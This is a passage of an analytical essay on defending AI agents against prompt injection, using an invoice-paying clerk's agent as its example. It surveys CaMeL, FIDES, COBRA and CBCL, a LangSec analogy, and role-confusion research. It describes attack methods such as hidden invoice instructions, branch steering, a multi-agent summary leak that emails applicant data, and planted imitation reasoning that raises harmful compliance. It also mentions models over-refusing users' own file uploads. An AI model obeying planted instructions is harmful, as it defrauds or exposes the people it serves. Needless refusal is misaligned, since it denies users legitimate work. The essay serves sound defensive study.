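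The simplest way to apply the principle to an agent is to give it fewer tools. An agent that only summarises invoices doesn't need access to the firm's bank account. But the clerk wants the agent to read a stranger's file and then send money, so it needs both abilities.

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, a planner and a reader. The planner sees the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never sees the untrusted file. The reader sees the file but has no tools. It returns the information the planner asked for, and ordinary software passes it to the next tool without showing it to the planner.

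### The invoice in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed this idea into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. It could process the clerk's invoice as follows:

1. The planner receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, obtains the total and the account number, and schedules the payment.
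2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the invoice and gives it to the reader.
3. The reader returns the total and the account number in the format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter stores both values and labels them with where they came from and who may see them.
5. Before the interpreter calls the payment tool, it runs a policy, a piece of code that checks the values and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

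Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the firm's records to a stranger. The reader may try to follow it, but the reader cannot send email, and the planner's program has no step that does so. Researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan.

A hidden instruction to use a different account number is harder to stop, because the program already contains a payment. The reader can return the attacker's number, and only the policy can prevent the interpreter from using it. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule:

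AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that depends on an untrusted source. Under this rule, the program may never send money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. CaMeL checks its policies just before each tool call. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks rules like this one before the program starts and can prompt the planner to repair a program that breaks them.

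The rule would stop the theft, but it would also stop an honest payment if the program took the details from the invoice.

| Value | Source | Label | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | The invoice | Untrusted | No |
| Account number | The firm's supplier records | Trusted | Yes |
| Amount | The invoice | Untrusted | No |
| Amount | The clerk's request | Trusted | Yes |

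The firm could have the clerk type the amount, or relax the rule and accept the invoice amount if it matches an order. Either way, someone has to decide which sources to trust for which values.

### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also separates the planner from untrusted text, but its planner chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an integrity label, which records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

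When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal may read the supplier records, while Ben, Cal and Dee may read the invoice. The readers of a message that draws on both are

{Ada, Ben, Cal} ∩ {Ben, Cal, Dee} = {Ben, Cal}

so a policy can refuse to send that message to Dee.

When the agent fetches the invoice, FIDES stores the untrusted contents under a name and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass the contents to another tool or have the reader extract the total without having the text in its own context. It can also open the invoice directly, but FIDES then labels everything in the planner's context untrusted. A policy can then block any payment the planner requests.

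### Security and completed tasks

Both systems have done well on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injections while completing a comparable number of tasks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open untrusted text and then act on it.

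The policies also stopped much legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policies. Averaged over the four areas, however, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no policies. A better planner recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

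Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested newer models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), using a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. They put CaMeL in each agent but used no policies, so all the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
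|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

These attacks are too weak against the strongest models to show how much protection CaMeL adds. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean the model is immune, and the adaptive attacks in the Pictionary study sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.5.

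The same researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Developers also had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see.

### Agents that act on screenshots

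Separation is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, since it normally needs to see the result of one click before choosing the next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL by having the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. The reader looks at the screen and reports which situation has arisen, and the program follows the matching branch. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, wrote programs that averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

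An attacker cannot add a step to such a program but may be able to influence which branch it takes. If something on the screen misleads the reader, the program can follow a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Checking the reader's report against the page's code or with a second model did not reliably stop it.

Policies are also harder to write for these agents. Software can check the amount and recipient in a call to a payment tool, but a click only has a position on the screen, and the same click might open a harmless page or confirm a transfer.

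Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that a fixed plan alone gave little protection. Of 74 attacks, 67 succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 against CaMeL-NOVA, which relies on a fixed plan. Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch of the plan before the agent looks at anything untrusted. These limits may specify which websites a branch can contact and which values it can send. Ordinary software then checks the web request that a click produces, not the click itself. None of 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. The researchers designed the benchmark to test these protections, so the result is stronger evidence that the checks work than that they cover every attack.

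A model also writes the limits, and it can make mistakes. In a check of 30 cases, it got 28 right, but in one of the two it got wrong, the limits allowed an action the user had not authorised.

The next table shows how many of 361 ordinary computer tasks the agents completed, with up to five attempts per task. COBRA used the same model as both planner and reader.

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
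|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 (51.0%) | 140 (38.8%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 152 (42.1%) | 92 (25.5%) |

In this test, COBRA limited only which websites the agent could contact. An attacker can still misuse a site that the user has approved, and in another benchmark, all 14 attacks of that kind succeeded against this setting. COBRA stopped them when the researchers supplied a list of the operations available on each site, but few sites publish such a list. A small test suggests that using these lists only slightly reduces the number of tasks COBRA can complete. When the researchers generated lists for 18 of the browser tasks, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 that it had completed without them.

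### A small language for the reader's answers

In LangSec terms, the reader's answers are input to the rest of the system, so a recogniser should check them before anything acts on them. Checking the answers is much easier than checking the invoice, because amounts written as some digits, a decimal point and two more digits form a regular language, whereas nobody can write a grammar for honest invoices.

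Restricting the reader to a small set of answers also limits how much of an instruction it can pass on. A choice among n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits.

| Answer | Possible values | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| An amount up to $9,999.99 | 1,000,000 | About 20 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10,000,000,000 | About 33 bits |
| 100 letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | About 475 bits |

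FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label. A policy might let the planner see a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, because one bit cannot contain a command, but keep longer text hidden. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the scores don't measure how well it works.

Limiting the amount of information does not limit the harm. If the planner checks whether a manager has approved the invoice, a false "yes" may be enough to release the money. A 33-bit account number is too short to contain an instruction, but it can identify the attacker's account, and the recogniser will accept it. The recogniser would also accept the stored total from the budget spreadsheet in place of the one on the screen.

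The agent language CBCL applies the same idea to messages between agents. As O'Connor explains in *CBCL* (2026), it has eight basic kinds of message, such as asking and replying, and agents define new vocabulary in terms of these. Its three safety rules are:

- A definition may not refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.
- It must stay within limits on nesting, length and checking time.
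- It may not change the meaning of the eight basic kinds.

O'Connor also proved that the parser accepts exactly the messages the grammar allows, which should prevent two agents from parsing the same message differently.

But a CBCL message can contain ordinary English in quotation marks, as in O'Connor's example of one agent telling another when a meeting will take place. The grammar has to accept any text there, including an instruction copied from a file. O'Connor acknowledges that CBCL cannot constrain what a message means, and treats what agents and tools do with it as outside the language's scope. A language model that receives the message could still obey the quoted text.

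### When a summary becomes a request

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can happen even when every agent has its own planner and reader. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A second agent fetched the applications from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction, and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL with GPT-5.2.

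The planted text never reached the planners of the database agent and the coordinator, and their programs did not change. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent's planner processed the planted instruction in that request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

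All nine attacks that got past CaMeL in the larger test succeeded because of the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that its planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. The fix requires knowing where the text came from, and a grammar for the message does not provide that information.

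FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless, so its policies don't check whether the reply is true. If a file misleads the reader into writing a false summary, the clerk may act on that summary even though the planted text never reached a tool.

### When the file decides the next step

A fixed plan works only if the planner knows what to do before seeing the file. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains. Paying an invoice to an account on record is data-independent if the clerk has supplied the amount, but doing whatever an email asks is not, because the right tool depends on the email.

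By their count, 5% of the office tasks in AgentDojo depend on the data in this way, compared with 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a hidden instruction works only if the agent does this. FIDES blocks most of these tasks, as intended.

In some cases, the planner can give the reader a short list of options. For an email, these might be to schedule a meeting, forward the message or do nothing. An attacker could still influence which one the reader picks, but could not add to the list.

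A menu does not help when the file is the only source of a critical value. Suppose a firm receives a letter, apparently from a supplier, giving a new bank account number. The firm's records contain only the old one. No label can show whether the letter is genuine, so someone should call the supplier on a phone number the firm already has.

### Asking the user

Designers often rely on the user to approve anything a policy cannot settle. Costa and colleagues warn that people stop reading these requests when they receive too many, and that attackers can trick people into approving them. The software also has to wait for the answer. hapticpaper's *Notion AI* (2026) summarises a later PromptArmor report in which Notion asked whether the user trusted an outside link, but the browser had sent the data before the user could refuse.

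Hidden text can also mislead the clerk, who will judge a request by the invoice on the screen. If the agent only asks "Pay this invoice?", the clerk may approve the account number on the page while the agent uses a different one from the hidden text. The firm can reduce this risk by having ordinary software display the exact amount and account number that the payment tool will receive. A careful clerk could then notice that the request is for $1,000,000 while the page shows $1,000. This works less well for a long contract, because the clerk would have to reread the document to find where the summary differs from it.

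COBRA asks for missing information before it reads anything untrusted. It did so for 20 of 22 requests that lacked a critical value. In a separate test on 11 tasks, it completed 10 when a simulated user supplied the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the value on file, it completed none, because it had no trusted way to obtain that value. None of the attacks in this test succeeded.

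COBRA treats any value the clerk types as trusted, wherever the clerk got it. If the clerk copies an account number from a fraudulent invoice, COBRA will treat the attacker's number as the clerk's own instruction. Checking the number against the firm's supplier records could catch the fraud, as it could have before the firm had an agent.

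## Where the LangSec analogy holds and where it fails

Checking an account number against the firm's supplier records works equally well whether the attacker hid the number or printed it in bold. LangSec is a theory of how programs read input, so its value here depends on how far hidden instructions are a reading problem. Von Hippel and Miyazono consider AI security a LangSec problem. For documents, that claim would need four premises:

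1. A decidable grammar, meaning one that a program can always check, can define valid input.
2. The harm comes from acting on input before recognising it.
3. Designers can make two readers of the same input agree.
4. Once a program has recognised its input, it does only what the input language allows.

If all four were true of agents, a good enough recogniser in the ingestion pipeline would protect the clerk.

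### A grammar for honest invoices

A grammar can define a valid PDF, at least for a restricted version of the format. But a valid file can still make the firm's agent do harm, and those are the files the firm wants to keep out. The set of safe invoices is decidable, because a limit on file size makes the number of possible invoices finite. But nobody can list the safe ones, or write a rule that generates the list, because nobody can say in advance which sentences will mislead a model.

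A defender of the analogy can reply that the firm should follow LangSec's advice and accept only simple input. Suppliers could fill in a form with three fields, for a supplier number, an amount and a date. Each field would have a regular grammar and no room for a sentence. This would keep instructions out, but it would also remove most of the reason for using a language model, since ordinary software can read three such fields. If the form also had a box for a description of the goods, an instruction could go there, as it can in CBCL's quoted text.

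### Acting too early

In shotgun parsing, a program acts on the start of a file before it has checked the rest. A language model with a whole invoice in its context processes all of it before writing the first word of a reply. It may still follow an instruction in the last line, so waiting longer would not help.

The premise is more convincing for tool calls. The agent harms the firm through calls that ordinary software carries out, and that software can check each call first. In von Hippel and Miyazono's database example, a recogniser that accepted only a single customer lookup would reject an extra command included as part of the customer's name. But a payment to an attacker has the same form as a legitimate one, so a recogniser that checks only form would accept it.

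### Making the clerk and the model agree

The analogy is strongest here, because a pipeline can compare the two readings of each file or give the model only the displayed page.

Unlike a parser, the clerk may miss small print that the model reads. The firm can address this by defining the human view as whatever is legible on the displayed page. Judge Spader used much the same standard when he punished the litigant who hid text in court filings. The rule is workable but leaves borderline cases, such as very faint lettering.

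But two readers can agree on what a page says and still respond differently. Suppose the invoice states in ordinary type that this month's payment should go to a new account. The clerk and the model both interpret the sentence correctly, but the clerk phones the supplier while the model changes the payment, and comparing their readings would not reveal this difference.

### What a recognised input can do

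A program that prints door signs from room bookings can do nothing worse than print a wrong sign, and its designers can work out what it will do with every valid record. Nobody can do that for a language model, because its input can include any sentence and its response depends on what it learned in training, not on a specification.

The fourth premise is therefore false for the model, but it can be true for the system around it. CaMeL, for example, fixes the agent's program before a model reads the file, so nothing in the file can add a step. This guarantee comes from restricting what the agent can do, so it would hold even if no program had checked the file.

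### Two questions about a file

The premises combine two questions that are better treated separately: whether the model's input differs from what the person sees, and whether the file contains an instruction.

| | No instruction | An instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The person and the model see the same thing | An ordinary invoice | A command printed in plain sight |
| The person and the model see different things | The budget that displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000 | A hidden command |

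LangSec explains how the model can receive something different from what the clerk sees, as with the budget and the hidden command. It explains little about the visible command, because the clerk and the model read the same thing.

The table also shows why one defence cannot replace another. If the pipeline gives the model only the displayed page, the model sees the same budget as the clerk and never receives the hidden command, but the attacker can print the command visibly instead. If training makes the model ignore commands in files, neither hidden nor printed commands work, but the budget still misleads it. Claude Opus 5.5 resists planted commands well, yet it accepted the inflated total when Li gave it the extracted text of an invoice.

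Real files don't always fit the table. An ordinary invoice often includes the words "please pay within 30 days", which are grammatically an instruction.

### The same sentence as data and as a command

Suppose a clerk gives an agent a supplier's letter that contains the sentence "Send a copy of this letter to the accounts department." If the clerk asks for a French translation, the agent should translate the sentence and send nothing, but if the clerk asks it to do what the letter says, it should send the copy.

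The file D is the same in both cases, so a recogniser that examines only D gives the same answer, R(D), about whether the file contains a command for the agent. That answer can't be right for both requests. Whether a string is an instruction therefore depends on what someone has asked the agent to do with it, not on the string alone.

The recogniser could also examine the clerk's request U and compute R(D, U), but the request is ordinary English too. If the clerk writes "deal with this letter", deciding whether the request covers a particular sentence in it takes the kind of judgement that a grammar was supposed to make unnecessary.

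Wording still provides some evidence of an attack. Suppliers rarely address remarks to AI models, so a filter for such remarks can catch crude attacks. But David C warns against relying on lists of bad phrases, because attackers can rephrase a command in endless ways.

Perhaps the difference is where the text came from. The clerk may give the agent orders, but the supplier may not, whatever words either uses. Software such as FIDES can record a text's source without understanding the text. This rule correctly rules out the translation request as an order, because it came from the supplier.

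The rule is less helpful when the clerk tells the agent to follow the letter. The clerk has then given the supplier's words some authority, and the agent has to work out how much. If the letter asks the agent to send the accounts department a copy and later asks for the firm's customer list, the clerk presumably authorized only the first request. Both requests came from the supplier, so the agent can distinguish them only by comparing their meaning with what the clerk asked for.

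The source of a text can also be hard to establish. People paste other people's text into their own messages, and an application may label the whole message as the user's. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that need attention. Zhang and colleagues treat every user-supplied document as untrusted, even if the user wrote it, because software generally cannot verify its source. This is cautious, but it means that the clerk's own notes have no more authority than a stranger's invoice.

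Even so, source is a better criterion than wording because software can often check it. But a grammar for the file cannot express the source, because a thief and an honest supplier could send identical files.

### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command to a database. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, considers the comparison dangerous because developers may expect prompt injection to have a proper remedy, as SQL injection does.

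The remedy is the parameterised query. Suppose a website needs to find a customer by name. The developer gives the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The command is fixed before the name is filled in, so the database searches for whatever is in the blank as a name, even if it is written as a command.

A prompt has no such blank. Quotation marks or tags around the invoice are no more binding than role labels, because a language model has no fixed grammar for them. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as "neither a SQL parser nor a human reader". David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that developers should concentrate on reducing its likelihood and impact. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which caused a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare on websites.

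This argument is convincing about guarantees inside the model. It is weaker evidence about how often models will fail, since a system that predicts the next token can still learn to predict a reply that ignores a planted instruction.

Something close to the database remedy also exists outside the model. CaMeL writes its program first and fills in values from the file later, much as a parameterised query does. David C's advice is compatible with this, because he recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do and cites the CaMeL paper as an early example of mitigation by design. The analogy is incomplete, though, because a strange name in a database search is usually harmless, while an attacker's account number in a payment command can cost the firm money.

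### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The programmer Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a runnable program, had permission to write to a company's billing records. A user without that permission asked it to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

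The usual remedy is to make the user supply the permission along with the file name, so the compiler can't use its own authority by mistake. David C argues that a language model is different because it is "inherently confusable", so designers can limit the damage but cannot remove the confusion.

He recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier cannot make payments from the firm's bank account, so an agent that has read the supplier's invoice shouldn't be able to either. The rule would stop the theft, but it would also stop the agent from paying legitimate invoices, unless a separate component that had not read the invoice made the payment.

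The confused deputy problem explains the visible command as easily as the hidden one, because it doesn't matter who can see the text. It explains the error in the misleading budget example less well than LangSec does, because the agent there acts only on the clerk's authority.

### How models judge who is speaking

To act as a deputy, a model has to identify the source of the text it reads. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates how models do this. Role labels in a model's input mark text from the developer, the user and tools, as well as the model's own reasoning and replies. In ordinary conversations, the style of the text nearly always matches its label, so a model could identify the source by style and still appear to follow the labels.

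To separate the two, the researchers took passages of ordinary web text and put each passage under all five labels. Since the words stayed the same, only the labels could account for differences in a model's internal state. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the label from that state. If h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one token, the probe calculates

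P(role | h)

which is the probability that the token belongs to a given role. They call this probability "Userness" for the user's role and "CoTness" for the model's own reasoning, after "chain of thought".

They tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening and looked at the passages of reasoning. The labels made almost no difference.

| Labels on the conversation | Average probability that the passages are the model's reasoning |
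|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% |

With everything labelled as the user's, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning came from the user.

That result came from one conversation and one model, but a larger test gave similar results. The researchers took 200 real conversations and labelled the users' messages as tool output, which is how an invoice reaches a model when the agent fetches it from a mailbox. Across four models, the probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

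Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion affects behaviour. They planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for granting a harmful request. Without this text, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of such requests, even under standard attacks. Adding it raised the average to about 60%, with rates of 17% to 52% for the GPT-5 family and above 80% for the three other models.

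The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd reasons succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers kept the argument and reworded it so that it no longer sounded like a model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. Rewording can change more than style, but since absurd reasons also succeeded, the original versions probably didn't work because they were more persuasive.

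In another test, closer to the clerk's situation, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a private file to an outside server. When the command was only made to look like a request from the user, it succeeded at most 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%, depending on the model.

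Finally, the researchers made 1,000 attempts with the same command in 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. They sorted the attempts by how strongly the probe associated the command with the user. The success rate was 2% in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The scores come from the model's state before it writes anything, so Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the true source and the probe's estimate might serve as a warning.

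When the application records that a passage came from a tool but the model treats it as the user's, the mismatch resembles a parser differential. LangSec's usual remedy would be to give both the same parser, but the model learned its way of identifying sources in training, so developers can't simply replace it.

Ye and colleagues' results don't quite support their further claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. The probes learned to tell the labels apart on neutral text, so the labels must leave some trace. When the researchers removed the style from the imitation reasoning, the probe gave a 63% probability that the text came from the user, its true source. The labels apparently matter when the style gives no strong hint, but style outweighs them when the two conflict. A linear probe might also miss a separate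 record of the source elsewhere in the model. The researchers probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work.

One reader of Schneier's (2026) *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, which discussed the study, compared the labels to in-band signalling. Telephone networks once sent control tones over the same line as callers' voices, so people who could imitate the tones could make free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. The comparison fits well, but most language models have no separate channel for instructions. Another reader compared prompt injection to social engineering, in which a criminal deceives a person into helping. People still sometimes misjudge who is entitled to give them orders, so firms limit the damage by requiring a second signature on large payments.

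### Is an obedient model a weird machine?

An agent that sends private files to a stranger seems to perform the kind of unintended computation known in LangSec as a weird machine. The attacker's sentence serves as the program, and the agent uses its tools to carry it out.

However, a model is meant to follow text. In Heartbleed, OpenSSL broke its own protocol at an identifiable step. When a model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, it uses the same ability that it uses to follow instructions from the clerk using it, and no step in the calculation violates a specification. The model has made a mistake, like an office worker who follows a forged memo, but it has not become a different kind of machine.

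The term therefore suits the agent as a whole better than the model. The firm can specify that its agent must never pay an unknown account, so a payment that breaks this rule is clearly unintended. The term fits the model itself more closely in the case of the imitation reasoning, because developers do specify that outside text must not count as the model's own thoughts. It may fit altered pixels that form no words best, because no person would call them an instruction.

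The choice of term affects what engineers try to fix. They can remove a coding error such as Heartbleed without changing the program's intended functions. But a model would be useless if it could not follow written instructions, so engineers have to restrict when it follows them or what it can do as a result.

### Learning a distinction that no grammar states

A model might learn to distinguish legitimate instructions from planted ones very reliably, even though no grammar can separate the two. Models have learned many distinctions that nobody can write down as rules, much as a person can recognise sarcasm without being able to define it. A model also has information that a file recogniser lacks, including the user's request and the apparent purpose of the document.

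Published tests give this reply considerable support. The table shows attack success rates for Anthropic's models.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Very strong" attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
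| Claude Opus 4.8 | A general Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same general Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests differ, so only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared directly. The success rate fell by almost two-thirds between them.

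Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, that model was the company's most robust yet on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic has since released another model, as it announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

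Google's models have done much worse in outside tests. Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed attacks on several vendors' models in AgentDojo, with untrusted content supplied as text. The attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7, 0.8% on GPT-5.5 and 83.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a capable model, so general ability alone evidently doesn't make a model resistant.

Even the best results do not rule out successful attacks. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. But real attackers do not choose at random, and the adaptive attacks in the Pictionary study sometimes succeeded against Opus 4.7, although the fixed attacks had never succeeded against it in AgentDojo.

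Repeated attempts matter too. If each attempt had an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For Opus 4.5, with p = 4.7%, this predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. The shortfall suggests that every attempt failed in some cases while attacks succeeded easily in others, so an average rate may describe neither kind well. A low rate can still produce many victims. If the 2.0% for Opus 5 held outside the test, a criminal who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 firms could expect to succeed at about 20 of them.

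Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how the text arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content than when the attacker typed them directly. Files reach agents by the more vulnerable route.

Some published figures describe a whole product rather than the model alone. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, as in the company's products, a separate classifier could block a request and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Testing with this setup is a sensible way to measure the risk to customers, but it does not show how well Fable 5.1 itself distinguishes planted instructions from legitimate ones.

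Ye and colleagues doubt that models have learned the right distinction. They think models mostly memorise what known attacks look like, which would explain why a new style of attack succeeded against models with nearly perfect scores. If so, each improvement will last only until attackers find another style. Memorising attacks also causes errors, because a model that distrusts every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user. But Ye and colleagues' behavioural tests stopped at GPT-5, and later training may have changed how models identify a source. Resisting an unfamiliar style of attack would be evidence that a model had learned something more general, which good results on known attacks cannot show.

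A trained model is a de facto recogniser in the LangSec sense. It determines which sentences the agent will act on, but nobody can state exactly which ones. Unlike the scattered checks in a shotgun parser, it has improved quickly under testing. But whereas a grammar changes only when someone edits it, what a model accepts can change with every release in ways that nobody specified. Opus 5.5 had good injection results, for example, but Anthropic also found it more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.
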